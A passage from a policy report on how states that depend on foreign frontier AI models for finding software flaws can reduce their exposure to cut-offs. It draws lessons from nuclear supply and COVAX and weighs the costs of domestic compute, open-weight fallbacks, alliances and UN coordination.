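Civilian help also led to weapons. India, which never joined the treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Suppliers then formed a group to restrict sensitive exports, and some developing countries complained that this broke the promise in Article IV. North Korea built up its nuclear programme while it was a member of the treaty, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

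A similar bargain for AI would be harder to check. Inspectors can measure uranium and seal equipment, but they could not easily tell whether a ministry had used a report of a flaw to repair its own server or to break into someone else's. States are also unlikely to give up cyber espionage in return for access to a model. They might accept narrower conditions, such as searching only their own code and letting the developer keep records of each search.

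Nuclear policy also offers a precedent for guaranteed supply. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which a member can buy if its normal supply fails for political reasons. No single supplier government can withdraw that uranium. A neutral body could hold a copy of a frontier model in the same way, but the developer would have to agree, the copy would be a target for theft, and it would fall behind newer models within months.

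### Vaccines: late deliveries, then unused doses

COVAX, an international programme launched in 2020, aimed to deliver two billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021. Richer countries signed their own contracts with manufacturers and took much of the early supply. COVAX shipped its billionth dose in January 2022 and had delivered nearly two billion by the time it closed at the end of 2023.

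One of COVAX's main suppliers was the Serum Institute of India. In spring 2021, as infections in India surged, the Indian government held back most vaccine exports, and the company did not resume deliveries to COVAX until November. The company was willing to supply the doses, but COVAX's contract with it could not override the government's decision. A hospital with a contract for Mythos could lose access in the same way if the US government intervened.

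When supplies improved, many countries could not use all the vaccine doses they received. Some lacked refrigerators, health workers or transport, and donors often sent doses that were about to expire. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason. Sending states thousands of software fixes without people to install them would repeat this mistake.

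Software fixes should be easier to share than vaccines, because every state can install the same fix at once, while each vaccine dose can go to only one person. Only access to the model itself uses up scarce capacity, and a state that loses access keeps the repairs it has already made. However, a state could also use a model to attack a neighbour, so those sharing access would need to vet recipients, which vaccine donors did not have to do.

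## What dependent states can do for themselves

Producer states and their companies can stop sharing anything they now share. To be less exposed to their decisions, a dependent state can train its own frontier model, run one that someone else has trained, or bargain for better terms. Woodward and Rogoyski advise nearly all states against training their own and recommend a mixture of the other two options.

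### Why almost no state can train a frontier model

Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier model's final training run, counting only hardware and energy, has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Epoch AI, which made the estimate, found slower growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016 and expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) put the growth in computing used for training at fivefold a year. If each dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing each year, costs would again grow about 3.5-fold a year. Epoch AI has also since reported, in *The finances of AI*, that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling every year.

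A determined state can afford to match an old frontier model, but not a current one. If a frontier training run costs $1 billion today and the cost grows 3.5-fold a year, a frontier run would cost about $12 billion in two years. Better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of ability roughly every eight months, so by then a state could match today's frontier for about $125 million.

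The final training run is only part of the expense. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's public AI programme, draws about 5 megawatts. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion and would draw about two-fifths as much power as Kenya does at peak demand. In Epoch AI's analysis, research staff account for 29 to 49% of development costs, and few people outside the leading companies have done this work.

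The Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* is more optimistic. It argues that mid-sized economies could train competitive models if they pooled their computing power, data and researchers, and notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have left to work in one of those two countries. Money is the larger obstacle. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) compares the EU's plan for large AI data centres, worth about €30 billion with private investment, with the more than $700 billion that five American companies may spend in 2026. The European sum is about 5% of the American one, and Europe would spend it over several years. A pooled effort might produce a good model, but probably not one at the frontier.

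### What a smaller budget buys

A state can buy four kinds of more limited control for tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates.

| What the state does | Cost | Risk it removes | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs open-weight or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Someone abroad switches off the service | The model ages, and new chips come from abroad |
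| Controls its data and can audit AI systems | Modest, mostly for lawyers and officials | Foreign companies see sensitive data | Foreign spies can still break in |
| Adapts open-weight models to national needs | Under $10 million per model | Developers neglect small languages and markets | The original model's weaknesses carry over |
| Tests models and trains staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | The state cannot judge what it buys | Closed models need the developer's permission, and staff may leave |

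Running a model domestically does the most for a state's own software. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. The cluster costs above imply $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so the hardware would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip and would also need a building, electricity and engineers. The much larger sum in the table is for machines that would serve a whole government and its critical infrastructure.

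Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to store the model's weights themselves and to own enough machines to run them. A cloud company can stop offering an open-weight model as quickly as a developer can close an account. A closed model licensed for domestic machines could keep working after a cut-off, depending on the contract, but its owner could refuse to update it or renew the license.

A ministry that runs the model itself also keeps its own source code away from foreign companies. Renting space in a local data centre gives less protection if the owner is American, because a 2018 US law lets American authorities demand data that American companies control, even data stored abroad.

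Adapted national models help least with finding software flaws, because programming languages are the same in every country. They are more useful for spotting deceptive emails in Swahili or answering a local official's questions about an alert.

Independent testing shows whether the fallback is good enough. A ministry could collect 50 flaws that it has already repaired, give the model the old code and count how many it finds. This would be a better measure of how well the model works on the ministry's own systems than a score on a browser benchmark.

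Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that organisations use at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer states, keep an open-weight model in reserve and regularly practise switching to it. Using suppliers in different producer states means sending work to both American and Chinese companies. A tax ministry may not want either country to have its code, and some states have promised the United States that they will limit their cooperation with China. For those states, one American service and a stored open-weight model would be more realistic. In a June 2026 memorandum, the US president told national security agencies to take similar precautions by using models from diverse suppliers and keeping control of their own systems.

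### A trailing model as a fallback

Under this plan, a state falls back on a weaker model just when its attackers may have a stronger one. Woodward and Rogoyski concede this weakness, calling a trailing capability "a floor, not parity", but they argue that states don't need a frontier model for much defensive work, including sorting through logs, deciding which patches to install first and reviewing code.

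British tests give a rough idea of the loss on harder work. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. If progress was steady, the frontier improved by a factor of about 1.8 every six months:

6^(6/18) ≈ 1.8

A model six months behind would then complete about 55% as many steps. The loss may be smaller for finding a flaw in a single file, a more limited task at which open-weight models have done relatively well. A ministry could manage with such a model through a nineteen-day cut-off, but if it relied on one for several years, it would leave unrepaired some flaws that a foreign intelligence service could find.

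Winter-Levy (2026) argues in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* that a state's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI advances and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. A stored open-weight model may be enough if progress slows and the gap is small. If progress is fast and the gap is large, access to the best models matters more, and the United States has more reason to restrict it.

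A government does not know which of these situations it will face. Woodward and Rogoyski would welcome a slowdown but consider it imprudent to count on one, since recent forecasts of a plateau have repeatedly come too early. They also consider it imprudent to assume that the June order was an aberration, because governments tend to reuse powers that have worked once, and losing access for even a few months can do a state real harm.

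### Would the money protect more elsewhere?

Another objection is that a poor state should spend its money on basic security. Woodward and Rogoyski agree that money spent on securing critical infrastructure almost certainly buys more protection today than money spent on training a model. But few poor states are considering a frontier training run. Their harder choice is between basic security and running someone else's model within their own borders.

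A large domestic computing installation is poor value if it is used only to find flaws. Searching 40 government systems with a rented Mythos model would cost roughly $256,000 at the prices used earlier. A state that spent $50 million on its own machines could instead have paid for that search nearly 200 times, or replaced more than 80,000 old computers at $600 each. Such an installation makes sense only if hospitals, schools and tax offices use it every day and the security team gets a share of its time.

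The smaller installation for Kimi K3 is easier to justify as insurance. If $3 million of hardware lasts five years, it costs $600,000 a year. Suppose the state expects a 10% chance of a serious cut-off each year. The hardware pays for itself if having it during a cut-off saves more than

$600,000 ÷ 0.1 = $6 million

Staff and electricity costs would raise this threshold. A country that runs its own tax and payment systems could plausibly lose that much. One that runs mostly shared software would do better to install updates faster.

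Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend cheaper precautions that any organisation can take: giving its AI agents only the permissions they need, keeping them on a separate part of the network and recording what they do. These limit the damage from an agent that goes wrong, whoever built the model.

### Four programmes and what they still depend on

The United Arab Emirates has the most expensive of the four programmes compared here. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the country has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024. It has its own open-weight Falcon models and is building a five-gigawatt data centre campus with the United States. The campus uses American chips, so it can grow only while the US government keeps approving their export.

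The European Union has scaled back its plan for AI "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 chips each, since announcing it in February 2025. Brookings reports that the EU initially hoped to put €20 billion into them. The tender that opened on 30 July 2026 offers up to €10 billion of public money for up to seven, and the EU aims to attract at least €20 billion in private investment. The first will probably not operate before mid-2028. Europe will import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

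India concentrates on using AI rather than leading its development. Its government supports models such as Sarvam's, which are trained on Indian languages, for health and education. India has a new supercomputer, but the United Arab Emirates paid for it and its chips are American. Kenya offers geothermal power to foreign companies that want to build data centres. In 2024 Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 announced a $1 billion plan that included a data centre there. The partners bring the hardware and the software platforms, so the Kenyan government would need to reserve machines for itself in the contract to be sure of having a model to use in an emergency.

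All four programmes therefore still need foreign chips. Japan does too, since its Noetra project plans to train models for robots on about 27,500 chips from the American company Nvidia. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70% of the national projects it tracked had a foreign partner, four-fifths of them American. It concluded that building national data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly moves the dependence to another part of the technology.

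Depending on a chip supplier instead of a remote service can still help a state. If its chip supply stops, it has years to find another supplier, which ENISA did not have when it lost a remote service in June.

### Alliance or coordination

Chatham House describes two options for middle powers, meaning countries with some international influence but no frontier developer. They can align with the United States or China in the hope of getting advanced models, or they can coordinate with each other, sharing information and negotiating with AI companies as a group. Chatham House prefers coordination, warning that alignment may not secure access in a crisis.

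Nine days after the warning appeared on 3 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued an order that made no exception for Canada or any other ally. Being an ally had previously helped countries get access. Canada's cyber agency had joined Anthropic's programme on 2 June, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. The agency may have kept the older Mythos Preview after the order, as two American companies did, but it had no right to the new models.

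Moving closer to Washington did not bring quick relief either. MLex's *EU joins US-initiative to bolster AI tech supply chains* (2026) reports that the EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June. Commerce granted its first exemptions the next day, and European defenders were not on the list of exempted partners, though one day is too short to judge what joining was worth.

Acting as a bloc had mixed results. By early June the EU had an offer of Mythos from Anthropic and access to OpenAI's restricted model. But Britain's AI Security Institute had been testing Mythos Preview since April, and Canada also got access without a bloc. Acting together may have helped the EU more by extending access to more states than by getting it sooner. ENISA works for all 27 member states, including small ones such as Malta that would have had little to offer Anthropic on their own. The EU is a very large market, so its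 success is weak evidence of what a group of poorer states could obtain.

The EU could not prevent the cut-off because it had negotiated with the companies, while the US government made the decision. The Commission still had OpenAI's model, but that same month OpenAI limited the release of its next model at the US government's request, so supply from two American companies can be restricted at once.

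Analysts disagree about how middle powers could gain influence over Washington. Winter-Levy advises them to find parts of the AI supply chain that the United States cannot easily replace, as the Netherlands has with chipmaking machines. Brookings agrees that the dependence is mutual but warns against using it as a weapon, since that would invite the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. The disagreement hardly matters to Kenya, because American AI companies could buy everything it makes from other countries. Such a state may be able to gain influence only by joining with others.

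### Testing and scanning together

Government institutes that test AI models already have an international network, launched in November 2024 by ten members, including the EU, Britain, Kenya, Japan and the United States. Chatham House describes it as a loose network for sharing information about risks that was not designed for political action. It wants members to use the network to share warnings and send teams across borders during a crisis.

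Joint testing can be quick. The British and American institutes published their assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot AI presented the model. Kenya can read the results without paying tens of millions of dollars a year for its own tests. But the institutes may not test for what Kenya most wants to know, and no institute can test a closed model unless the developer agrees.

States could also search software for vulnerabilities together. If ten of them split the cost of the $3 million installation described above equally, each would pay $300,000. The difficulty is that they would all have to trust whoever runs the machines, who could see every member's code and its flaws.

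Dependent states could begin with software that many of them already share. ASYCUDA, a customs system from the United Nations trade body UNCTAD, runs in about a hundred countries, many of them poor. One thorough search for vulnerabilities could protect all of them if UNCTAD repaired the flaws and the customs offices installed the fixes.

Joint projects need someone who is responsible for the result. Brookings contrasts Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud infrastructure. Airbus had its own capital, a product to deliver and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little money and no organisation responsible for a product, and it never produced a rival to the American cloud companies. A shared scanning service would likewise need a budget, a named operator and a list of systems to search.

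### The United Nations and later agreements

The UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance to give every government a voice. Representatives from 170 countries attended its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Donmez, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, 2026). In written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' own capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (IT-Online, *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all*, 2026). The governments' priority fits the needs of states that lack people to test models or install fixes.

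Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with calls for an inclusive system of governance. Participants reached no binding agreement. UN officials discussed a fund to narrow the digital divide but did not say how large it would be. The next session is due in New York in 2027.

The Dialogue is an unlikely place to settle who gets access to models that find software flaws. Secretary-General António Guterres described it as being about civilian AI, but intelligence services have a strong interest in these models. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also reports that Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" and encouraged smaller groups of countries to act first.

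One such group formed in the autumn. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes a joint statement in which 20 countries and the EU, led by Norway and Finland, called for measures to control frontier models. Britain did not sign, although it has one of the strongest testing institutes. Chatham House considers the statement only a call to action, but a promising sign that middle powers are building ways to coordinate.

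The United States has continued to organise its partners too. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration under Pax Silica with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) reports that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had also joined the Norwegian and Finnish statement, so states can both align with the United States and coordinate with each other.

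The San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to protect sensitive technology from theft and hostile buyers. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) describes it as a shared effort to secure the foundations of AI, and mentions no promise that partners will keep access to American models. The signatories agreed to set up working groups, including one on AI adoption, where partners could ask for advance notice of restrictions and for their national cyber agencies to be exempt.
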